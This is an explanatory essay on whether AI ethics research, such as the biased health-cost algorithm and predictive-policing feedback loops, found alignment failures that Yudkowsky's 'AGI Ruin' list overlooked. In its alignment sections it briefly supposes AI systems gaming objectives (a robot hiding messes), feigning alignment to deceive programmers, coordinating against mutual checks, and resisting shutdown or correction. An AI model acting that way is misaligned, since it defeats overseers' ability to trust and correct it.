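# Whether research on AI's social harms found real alignment problems that the pessimists about AI doom ignored

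## The two research communities and the question between them

AI ethics and AI alignment are two fields of research on how artificial intelligence systems go wrong. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study systems already in use, such as software that scores criminal defendants for risk or screens job applicants, and ask whom they harm and who is responsible. Researchers in AI alignment study how to make a system do what people intend, and often focus on future systems far more capable than today's. The most pessimistic of them, a small circle around the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, think that a superintelligent AI (one much smarter than any human) built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. The two fields share few authors and venues. That leaves open the factual question of whether ethics researchers, while studying courts, employers and social media, had already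 found some of the failures that the pessimists fear, and whether the pessimists overlooked those findings.

### Research on sociotechnical harms

The relevant work in AI ethics is sociotechnical harms research, which treats harm as the product of a system together with the people and institutions using it. For example, whether a hiring tool wrongs an applicant depends on the model, the past decisions in its data, whether the manager treats its score as final, and whether the applicant can find out why they were rejected. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms into five kinds: demeaning depictions of groups, unequal distribution of goods such as jobs and loans, worse performance for some users than for others, harm between individuals such as harassment, and damage to society at large.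 They argue that technical fixes alone cannot remedy these harms because part of the cause is social.

Research on AI's social harms took shape as a field in the 2010s. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) traces it to data-mining researchers' worries about bias, which journalists then reinforced when ProPublica's *Machine Bias* investigation reported racial inequalities in the use of machine learning in pretrial detention. A series of workshops grew into the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, now known as FAccT. It first met in New York in February 2018, with 17 peer-reviewed papers. For its ninth meeting, in Montréal, FAccT (2026) reported 985 submissions and 325 accepted papers, in areas ranging from evaluation methods (115 papers) to law and policy (30).

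Early research in the field leaned towards mathematics. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) analysed the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 and found that fairness and machine learning dominated, at the expense of policy and governance. Critics inside the field had already complained of this. Typical questions are whether a system's errors fall more heavily on one group, who chose the quantity it predicts, and whether the person affected can contest the result. Dean and colleagues write that institutions already apply criteria for who gets what, often without spelling them out, and describe technical researchers as trying to translate those criteria into procedures with well-defined consequences.

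### The pessimists and the field around them

The pessimists are Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky founded the institute under another name in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and it only later turned to the safety problems such AI would pose, according to Burden's *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023). MIRI now describes its work as research and public outreach to help prevent human extinction. MIRI's *The Problem* predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

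The pessimists publish mainly on MIRI's website and LessWrong, a discussion forum where other writers respond in comments and follow-up posts rather than through peer review. Dean and colleagues noted that even AI safety as a whole had no independent conference in 2021. The pessimists typically ask how anyone could put a chosen goal into a system that no one programs line by line, how one would check that the goal is there, and whether such a system would let people switch it off.

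Many AI safety researchers use the pessimists' vocabulary without sharing their forecast. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential early research agenda, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thought that talk of superintelligence could lead to needless speculation, and they illustrated their five problems with a robot that cleans an office. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include every attempt to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, though many in the field treat those topics as marginal.

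Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) call the picture of two warring camps a caricature in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. They point out that both sides worry about competitive pressure between companies and about weak accountability, and support many of the same policies. They trace part of the disagreement to different estimates of how likely people are to build autonomous systems they cannot control. Ethics researchers tend to put that probability near zero for the foreseeable future, while alignment researchers think people will eventually build such systems if the technology keeps developing. It therefore makes more sense to compare what people wrote than which side they belong to.

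### Alignment and the ways it fails

Alignment, in its plainest sense, means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. If a driver asks a navigation app for the way home and it sends her down a flooded lane to save two minutes, the app is misaligned, because she would not want to take that route.

Writers disagree on whether "alignment" also covers whose intentions count. Burden calls a system aligned when it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By that definition, a landlord's screening software that turns away exactly the tenants he wants to keep out is perfectly aligned with the landlord. For many ethics researchers, the interesting question is whether his intentions should be the ones that count. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and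 Ethics Research*, write that safety researchers frame alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers frame it as a problem of justice. Bristow and colleagues say that calling a biased decision about somebody's credit or criminal record a "misalignment" is a euphemism.

A specification failure occurs when a system does well on the objective its designers gave it, but that objective is not what they wanted. Amodei and colleagues imagine rewarding a cleaning robot for an office free of messes. The robot might switch off its own vision so that it finds no messes, or cover them with something opaque. In either case, it would score well on the measure its designers chose without any malfunction.

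An oversight failure occurs when the people or institutions meant to notice and correct a system's errors do not or cannot do so. The same robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put aside mobile phones. The staff could tell it which objects to keep, but they don't have time to answer a question about every one, so they check rarely and some phones are thrown away. Amodei and colleagues treated oversight as a problem of limited staff time like this one, before Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe re-read their list of problems with deployed systems in mind. The definition also covers a supervisor who has time to check but approves everything anyway, and one who sees the error but has no authority to stop it.

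Things can also go wrong in training. Engineers score a modern AI system's behaviour and adjust the system automatically until the scores improve. They end up with whatever internal machinery happened to score well, rather than an objective they installed directly. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing an objective that would give people what they want if a system pursued it. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue that objective rather than another that coincided with it during training. The terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a June 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues that appears in AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI*.

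Suppose the cleaning robot's trainers score it without a single mistake, but in every training office the rubbish lies on the floor and people's belongings sit on desks. A robot that has learned to clear the floor will score exactly as well as one that has learned to clear away rubbish. The difference will show only in an office where people keep their bags under their chairs, because the first robot will take the bags too. This is a failure of inner alignment only, since the trainers chose the right objective. The distinction matters when comparing the two fields because evidence about badly chosen objectives may have no bearing on the inner problem.

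### The lethalities list

Yudkowsky (2022) set out the pessimists' case in 43 numbered points in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* ("the lethalities list" for short), which he posted on LessWrong on 5 June. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities roughly as broad as a human's or broader.

Yudkowsky's list has three parts. Points 1 to 9 concern the stakes. He argues that a sufficiently capable AI that is not aligned kills everyone, so people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He says building only weak, safe systems does not help, because somebody else will build a strong one. Points 10 to 36 are the technical core. He argues that developers can train a system only under conditions where its mistakes are survivable, and its good behaviour then has to carry over to conditions where they are not. He also argues that training a system on a perfect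 objective does not give the system that objective. His evidence is human evolution: natural selection optimised our ancestors only for passing on their genes, and it produced people who invented contraception. He adds that nobody can read a system's internal workings well enough to know whether it is planning harm, and that setting several AIs to check one another will fail once they can coordinate. Points 37 to 43 concern the field itself, which he thinks is making no real progress.

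In point −2 of the list's preamble, Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for alignment: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He would accept a powerful AGI that performed one world-changing engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He explicitly excludes getting AIs to argue well about moral dilemmas on which fairly reasonable people disagree. On this definition, a future in which AI hardened every existing form of discrimination would count as a success for alignment. Yudkowsky's claim is that practically all of the difficulty lies in having any survivors, not that such a future would be good. But much of what ethics researchers study falls outside alignment as he uses the word in the list, whatever they find about unfairness.

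Points 39 to 41 of *AGI Ruin* concern who can see the problem. In point 39 Yudkowsky says he worked all this out "using the null string as input", a programmer's way of saying that no one prompted him, and that he has little hope of real alignment work from people who waited for somebody else to persuade them. In point 40 he doubts that money could fix the shortage of such researchers. He writes that accomplished scientists from fields with quick, clear results may be no good in fields without them, and that paying them $5 million each would not make them see where the real difficulties are. According to point 41, a core alignment researcher is someone who could have written the list from scratch, and apparently nobody else did in the years when he left it unwritten. He allows that some people may have had the knowledge but not the ability to write it up, though he isn't hopeful.

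Yudkowsky's claim is about what other people failed to notice, so their work can count as evidence against it. By the time he posted the list, four years of FAccT proceedings were in print, 224 papers and abstracts by the count of Laufer and colleagues. On a strict reading, his claim concerns only how a superintelligence kills everyone, which was not the subject of those papers. On a looser reading, the talent he describes is the ability to see unprompted how a system with a reasonable-sounding goal goes wrong, and people can apply that talent to a credit score. If ethics researchers found some of the same difficulties independently, he was less alone than he thought. There would also be more reason to think the difficulties are real, since two groups with different training and politics would have found them. A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that outsiders were always going to find the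 easy items, and that only the lethal ones matter. Settling this means going through the findings one at a time.

### Three tests for each finding

Each finding is subject to three tests. One is whether it shares a mechanism with a feared alignment failure, meaning that the same steps lead from cause to harm. This test is needed because bad outcomes tend to look alike even when their causes differ. If a bank asks its engineers for a tool that charges poor customers more, and the tool does that, people suffer and a law may be the right remedy, but the system has done what the bank intended. If the bank instead asks for a tool that predicts who will repay a loan, and gets one that predicts whom debt collectors chase hardest, there is a gap between what the bank wanted and what it measured. The pessimists worry about gaps of that sort.

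Another test is whether the failure persists as systems become more capable. Amodei and colleagues write that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", while other accidents happen only because a system had too little data or too simple a model. A speech recogniser that mishears an accent because it was trained on few recordings of it needs more recordings. More data would not stop the robot that hides the mess, and more intelligence would make it better at hiding. The pessimists need this test as much as their critics do. In point 13 of the list, Yudkowsky argues that many alignment problems will not appear in weak systems at all. His example is an AI that deliberately acts more aligned than it is to deceive its programmers. If he is right, a catalogue of present failures will be incomplete even if every entry is accurate.

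The remaining test is whether the finding was missing from the pessimists' writing. A difficulty can be real and get worse as systems improve, but Yudkowsky may have described it years before. In that case the ethics researchers confirmed his view independently, which is valuable but is not evidence that the pessimists missed the problem. The lethalities list is not enough to settle this, because in point −3 of the preamble Yudkowsky assumes readers already know the older ideas of orthogonality (a system of any intelligence can have almost any goal) and instrumental convergence (almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off). A fair search has to include the earlier writing that the list relies on and compare when each side published.

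A finding could pass all three tests without having been ignored. People ignore research when they never come across it, or come across it and don't consider it. But they may also know it and have a reason to give it little weight, and Yudkowsky's list contains two possible reasons. He doesn't count harm to people who remain alive as part of the problem (point −2), and he considers the behaviour of weak systems a poor guide to the dangers of strong ones (point 13). Someone who accepts both points could read all the FAccT papers and leave the list unchanged. Even if the reasons are bad, that person hasn't ignored the research.

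We can't tell from a lack of citations whether the pessimists overlooked this work or considered and rejected it. The lethalities list names no ethics researcher, but it cites almost no research of any kind. A passage in which a pessimist describes the work accurately and explains why it didn't change their view would be better evidence that they had considered it. If a pessimist instead presented as new a problem that ethics researchers had published years earlier, that would suggest they hadn't known about the work.

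## Systems that predict the wrong thing accurately

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who should get them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, October 2019) examined one widely used product. The software accurately predicted the quantity it was designed to predict, but that quantity was a poor stand-in for what the hospitals wanted to know. Companies usually keep such algorithms secret, so outside researchers have to guess at the cause of any unequal results. This team had the algorithm's inputs and scores, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' medical records.

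### How need became cost

The hospitals wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can observe benefit directly, because that would require knowing how each patient would fare both with the programme and without it. Health systems therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest need for care would benefit most. Need is hard to measure too, so the developers used each patient's total medical costs in the following year as the label, meaning the answer they trained the algorithm to predict.

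The algorithm drew on a year of insurance claims, which recorded age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medication and past costs. The developers left race out. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients for enrolment if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider whether the programme would help.

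Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at this hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the same score, the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure readings than White patients with the same score.

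The team then simulated an algorithm without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measured need by the number of chronic conditions, which is itself a proxy, though a closer one than cost. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so anyone who compared only their share of those selected with their share of the sample would have thought the original algorithm favoured them.

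The algorithm was close to unbiased by the measure its makers used. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025), a set of MIT lecture slides, reproduces the relevant pages of the study. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The study suggests several reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic, competing demands from jobs and childcare, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. It concludes that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

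### Why a better predictor does not help

Suppose each unit of need costs $1,000 a year in group A and $750 in group B, because people in group B see a doctor less often. The hospital enrols everyone whose predicted cost reaches $6,000. Someone in group A qualifies at a need of 6, and someone in group B only at a need of 8. A woman in group B with a need of 7 will cost $5,250, so she does not qualify, while a healthier man in group A with a need of 6 does.

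Suppose the developers improve the algorithm. The old version was sometimes wrong by $1,000 in either direction, so it occasionally enrolled the woman by mistake. The new version correctly predicts $5,250 for her every time, but the two groups' thresholds are still 6 and 8. More data or a better model would only improve the estimate of cost, and the inequality is in the costs themselves. If the developers predicted need instead and set the cut-off at 7, both groups would have the same threshold.

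Obermeyer and colleagues tried different labels on their own data, training three new predictors in the same way: one for total cost, one for avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and one for active chronic conditions. All three predicted each other's targets reasonably well. They differed most on cost. The 3% of patients ranked highest by the cost predictor accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the 3% ranked highest by the chronic-conditions predictor.

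The researchers also contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company kept the model and inputs but switched to a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Autor recounts that the excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

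### A failure of measurement

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many of the harms in the fairness literature come from this kind of substitution. It uses two terms from the social sciences. A *construct* is something that can't be observed directly, such as need or teaching ability, and an *operationalisation* is the measurable thing that researchers use for it. Computer scientists mostly test whether a model predicts new cases of the measurable thing, while social scientists also test whether the measurable thing captures the construct, a property they call construct validity.

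Cost fails that test because it reflects access to care as well as illness. Jacobs and Wallach make the same complaint about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its makers define reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which counts false arrests and misses crimes that never lead to an arrest. Jacobs and Wallach also warn against validating one flawed measure with another. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other arrest-based tools, but that agreement would prove little. Similarly, the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used health care algorithms, including the one discussed above, by how accurately they predicted cost.

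*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 paper, is more sceptical of validity testing. It argues that a conventional check would have found cost to be a reliable measure of health-care use and cleared the model. That is true of a check against use, but Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem by checking against medical records, as Jacobs and Wallach's approach calls for.

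### Goodhart's law and its variants

Alignment researchers usually discuss bad proxies under the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody relies on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation causes the relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants:

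- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for noise. A basketball coach who recruits only by height will get tall players, but not the best ones.
- **Extremal.** The proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions and stops doing so at extremes. An instrument that measures wind speed well in a breeze may read too low in a hurricane.
- **Causal.** Someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. A teacher who alters students' marks has not taught them anything.
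- **Adversarial.** Other people respond to the proxy for their own ends. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

The health-care algorithm fits a case that Manheim and Garrabrant call an "ignored additional cause", in which a metric depends on both the goal and some other factor, *X*. Here the metric is cost, the goal is to identify need, and *X* is access to care. When a hospital picks the patients with the highest predicted costs, it gets people who are sicker than average but who also find it easier to see a doctor.

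Cost was a bad proxy for need even before hospitals began using the score, because the link between the two already differed between Black and White patients. A LessWrong post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that even the regressional variant of Goodhart's law doesn't resemble what the original law was about. On that narrower reading, the hospital case isn't an instance of Goodhart's law. It would become one if doctors learned how the score worked and ordered unnecessary tests to push their patients above the cutoff.

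A proxy can be unreliable from the start and also be gamed once people have a stake in it. Jacobs and Wallach describe school districts that judged teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. The teachers' ratings were erratic, and one experienced New York teacher got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Once jobs and money depended on the ratings, schools manipulated the test results and teachers taught to the test.

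People can find a proxy that is wrong from the start by comparing it with the real goal in existing data. That comparison misses proxies that break only under pressure, because the failure hasn't happened yet, and these are the ones the pessimists mostly worry about. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a MIRI paper, calls extremal failures "especially scary" because a system's behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

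### Optimising an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves how badly an incomplete objective can turn out. In its model, people care about several features of the world, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The designers give a robot an objective that includes only some of the features, and the robot pursues it as far as it can.

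In a simplified version of their example, there are four goods, the squares of their amounts can add up to at most 100, and people value the sum of the four. The best possible outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the designers mention only the first two goods in the robot's objective, and no good can fall below zero. The robot raises those two to about 7.1 each and lets the other two fall to zero, because it can trade any remaining amount of an unmentioned good for more of a mentioned one. Its score rises from 10 to about 14, but the total that people value falls from 20 to about 14.

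In that example the loss stops at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that under certain conditions it has no limit: whichever features the designers mention, complete optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than any level one cares to name. Several assumptions do the work:

- The objective is fixed and leaves something out.
- The robot optimises it completely.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact.)
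- At least one unmentioned feature can fall far enough to do the damage.

The theorem also suggests two remedies. If the robot leaves the unmentioned features unchanged, gains on its objective are real gains. People can also keep revising the objective, but this guarantees improvement only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligent system would meet the last two conditions.

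Other work suggests that overoptimisation isn't always so harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that pushing a proxy further can merely stop helping or can do harm, depending on how often the gap between the proxy and the goal is very large. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that existing work on Goodhart's law, including the incomplete-objective theorem, doesn't address which models would be informative about extinction.

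The hospital software only ranks patients. Unlike the robot, it can't take resources from elsewhere to improve its score. In the worked example, the unfairness stays at two units of need however accurate the predictor becomes. According to the theorem, a system with a wrong objective and the power to act on it can do increasing damage. The health-cost study provides good evidence that capable organisations choose wrong objectives, but none that the damage grows.

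### Is this just a labelling mistake?

A sceptic can say that all this is ordinary statistical error. Someone chose a bad label, and researchers noticed and removed 84% of the problem with a better one, without needing a theory of alignment.

The remedy was ordinary, as the sceptic says, but more data would not have reduced the error, and the usual accuracy checks could not reveal it. Finding it took outsiders with unusual access and a second set of records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study of the same problem, suggests that the search can require little data once somebody suspects the label. Its method identified the least biased label from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

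Relabelling also depends on having a better label to use. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates targets that people could measure but don't, such as detailed health needs, from targets that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour. Collecting more medical data can give a hospital better labels, but there is no way for a court to get a complete list of who committed crimes.

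People may keep the label even when they know about the problem. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, pays private insurers using a formula that predicts each patient's spending from characteristics such as age, sex and diagnoses. Officials fit the formula to past spending, which reflects unequal access to care. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, tested a version of it on 4.4 million people. They estimated that Black patients would have cost $518 more a year if they had used care as White patients with similar characteristics did. The formula's fit was only 12.7%, and adjusting it to pay for that difference reduced the fit by less than 0.1 percentage points. Spending is a more defensible target here than in the hospital case, because the formula is meant to pay for care. But the correction barely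 reduces accuracy, so whether to adopt it is a policy decision.

### Recent audits and proxy discrimination

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a similar substitution in British welfare. The Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraud but used inaccurate claims, including honest mistakes, as the label for its algorithm. Investigators later found that the algorithm made more errors for some groups, including some defined by age or disability.

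Coston proposes a test to catch such cases before deployment. It checks whether an algorithm predicts an acceptable outcome better than a forbidden one, such as the applicant's race. In a university admissions example, the model passed for gender, but the test could not establish that it passed for race. That result is inconclusive, since a sound model can also fail to pass. The test also requires someone to name the forbidden outcome in advance. A team that tested the hospital software only against race might have cleared it, because the problem was the cost label, which everyone considered acceptable.

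Leaving race or gender out of the inputs often doesn't help, because other inputs reveal it. Researchers call the result proxy discrimination, where "proxy" means a stand-in for group membership rather than for the goal. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured how much this matters using 1,112 real applications to a master's programme. They added a known bias to the admissions scores, raising men's and lowering women's, and trained models on the altered scores using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a document's content.

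The embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly, even without an explicit gender field. By the researchers' formula, a model that predicted the biased scores perfectly would reproduce about 91% of the added gap when an application's gender cues were changed from female to male. With less information about gender in the embedding, the model would have reproduced less of the gap. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports the same pattern across several datasets. Biased labels did more harm where other features revealed group membership, and did no significant harm in two datasets where those features mostly didn't reveal it.

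Isley and colleagues also found a remedy. They had language models score each application on hundreds of criteria relevant to admission, such as coursework and work experience, and trained the predictor on those scores instead. Gender disparities shrank and the quality of the selected students improved. They caution that not every biased result comes from a biased label. Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which penalised CVs containing the word "women's", may have lacked information about relevant skills and used gender instead, in which case better information would have helped.

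### The three tests

The health-cost case is a specification failure, a mechanism it shares with a feared alignment failure: the algorithm predicted cost well, but the hospitals wanted to find need. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls an AI misaligned whenever it acts on a reward that differs from the true welfare of the relevant people, and this definition fits the algorithm well. The programmes were partly meant to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues consider cost a reasonable target for that reason. But the stated aim was to find people with complex health needs, and the manufacturer worked to change the target once it saw the results.

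The case resembles the alignment problem only in outer alignment, the choice of objective. The algorithm learned to predict cost, as its developers intended. The case is therefore not evidence about Yudkowsky's claim that a system trained on a perfect objective would still not adopt it, or about systems that resist correction.

Greater capability does not fix this failure, at least while the label stays the same. A perfect cost predictor would still produce the unequal thresholds, and richer inputs can pass more of a label's bias into the predictions. A more capable system might well contain the information that cost is a poor measure of need, but training it to predict cost does not reward it for predicting need instead. Greater capability can also help people who have already spotted the problem, as the language models did in the admissions study.

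The pessimists had written about the general idea. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, posted his four variants of Goodhart's law on LessWrong in December 2017. MIRI's *New paper* (2018) announced the longer version with Manheim in March 2018, 19 months before the health-cost study appeared. *Embedded Agency* followed in February 2019 and described how optimisation magnifies small differences between what people say they want and what they actually want. Neither field had the idea first, since Goodhart made his remark in 1975 and psychologists had been writing about construct validity since 1955. The ideas also spread between the fields. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), a paper about real-world harms from metrics, discusses Manheim and Garrabrant's categories.

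The pessimists' papers lacked an account of who bears the error. Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model treats the gap between proxy and goal as random noise, and represents an additional cause only as *X*. Obermeyer and colleagues identified *X* in a system affecting millions of patients, and showed that it left sicker Black patients without help that healthier White patients received.

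## Predictions that change the data they learn from

In the worked example of health costs, the gap between the two groups stayed at two units of need no matter how good the predictor became, but a feedback loop can make a gap grow. For example, a police department uses its records to decide to patrol a district. The officers find crime there and record it, and the department then uses the new records to send the next patrols to the same place.

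### The Oakland simulation

The best-known study of this loop, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), examines PredPol, an American company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by the police in Oakland, California. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. It gives each square of the city a baseline crime rate and, as in seismologists' models of aftershocks, raises the rate after every recorded crime by an amount that fades with time.

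Nobody has a full list of drug offences, so Lum and Isaac estimated drug use in Oakland by applying a national health survey to a synthetic population, a set of computer-generated residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two clusters of mostly non-White, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

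Lum and Isaac first let the algorithm choose target squares for each day of 2011. It would have directed police at Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. Lum and Isaac wrote that the software "is predicting future policing, not future crime". The disparity arose without a feedback loop, because the algorithm was only copying the pattern in the records.

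They then added the feedback loop by assuming that officers find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and feeding the extra crimes into later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in the targeted squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation shows what happens if extra patrols find extra crime, but not how strong the effect is in a real city.

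### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the problem with an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory. In the model, a town has one police officer and two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the matching district. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour.

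If the records start with 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B, and the officer chooses a district each day in proportion to its share of the records, the chance of a patrol in A starts at 60%. A patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district, so on average 60% of new records also come from A. In general, if A's share of the records is *x*, the chance of adding a record from A is 0.1*x* and the chance of adding one from B is 0.1(1 − *x*), so A's expected share of new records is also *x*. A's expected share of patrols therefore stays at 60%, even though the districts have equal crime.

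Chance will move any particular town away from that average. Ensign and colleagues use a known result that the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose mean is the starting share. If A starts with 60 records and the other district with 40, most towns end up sending between 50% and 70% of patrols to A. If each starts with one record, every final share is equally likely. An officer who chose her district by tossing a fair coin would soon learn that both had the same crime rate.

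Now suppose a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, and each district starts with 50 records. Patrols in proportion to crime would give B 11 out of every 21, or 52.4%. At the start, 52.4% of new records come from B, above its current 50%, so B's share tends to rise. Once it reaches 52.4%, B supplies 54.8% of new records. B's share of new records is always higher than its share of existing ones, so its share tends to keep rising until B gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share in this urn model converges to 100% with probability 1.

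The proof doesn't show how long this takes, however. With these numbers, the urn would typically need more than a trillion recorded crimes before B's share reached 90%. The process is faster when the districts differ more or old records are dropped sooner. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two Oakland districts, one with 31% more drug incidents than the other, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 days, the simulation converged on sending all patrols to the busier district, although sending 56.7% of them would have matched its share of the drug incidents.

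Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose those reports reflect the true crime rates and count as much as the officer's own findings. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the formula in *Runaway Feedback Loops* then gives B 53.6% of patrols instead of the correct 52.4%. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports do not remove the error, but here they shrink it from 48 percentage points to about one.

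### Discounting what patrols find

The proposed fix discounts each finding by how likely the police were to be there. Suppose A gets 90% of patrols. In 1,000 days, officers find 90 crimes on 900 patrols of A, and 11 crimes on 100 patrols of B. The department discards 90% of the findings from A, leaving 9, and 10% of those from B, leaving 9.9. This gives the true ratio of 10 to 11, as would any other division of patrols. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give extra weight to people they were less likely to sample.

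Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's inputs this way without changing the software, and its simulated forecasts then fluctuated around the correct ratio. The filtering relies on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more readily in one district than in the other, the filtering leaves that bias in the data.

### Evidence from police departments

PredPol responded to the Oakland study by saying it does not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. Still, people usually call the police about a stolen car but not about a drug sale. The urn model suggests this difference matters a great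 deal.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet. A random draw decided whether the boxes came from a forecasting algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which. The forecasts used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars.

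The racial make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when it didn't. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on the algorithm's days, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third, at 8.5% against 14.9%. Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of them co-founded PredPol.

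The trial is fairly good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more racially skewed than human analysts did over several months. It provides little evidence about the feedback loop, because the two kinds of map alternated at random from day to day and drew on the same growing records, so any drift in the records would have affected both. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) likewise object in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial did not examine where police concentrate after using the algorithm for a long time. Brantingham and colleagues themselves think pessimism may be warranted if a department forecasts from arrests or from crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

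The loop also depends on officers following the forecasts, which they often didn't do. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that officers spent fairly little time in the target boxes. Much of the recorded time came from vehicles that were out of service or driving through. The department's two tracking systems also gave very different totals. For one area, one system recorded 3,877 hours in a year and the other recorded 901.

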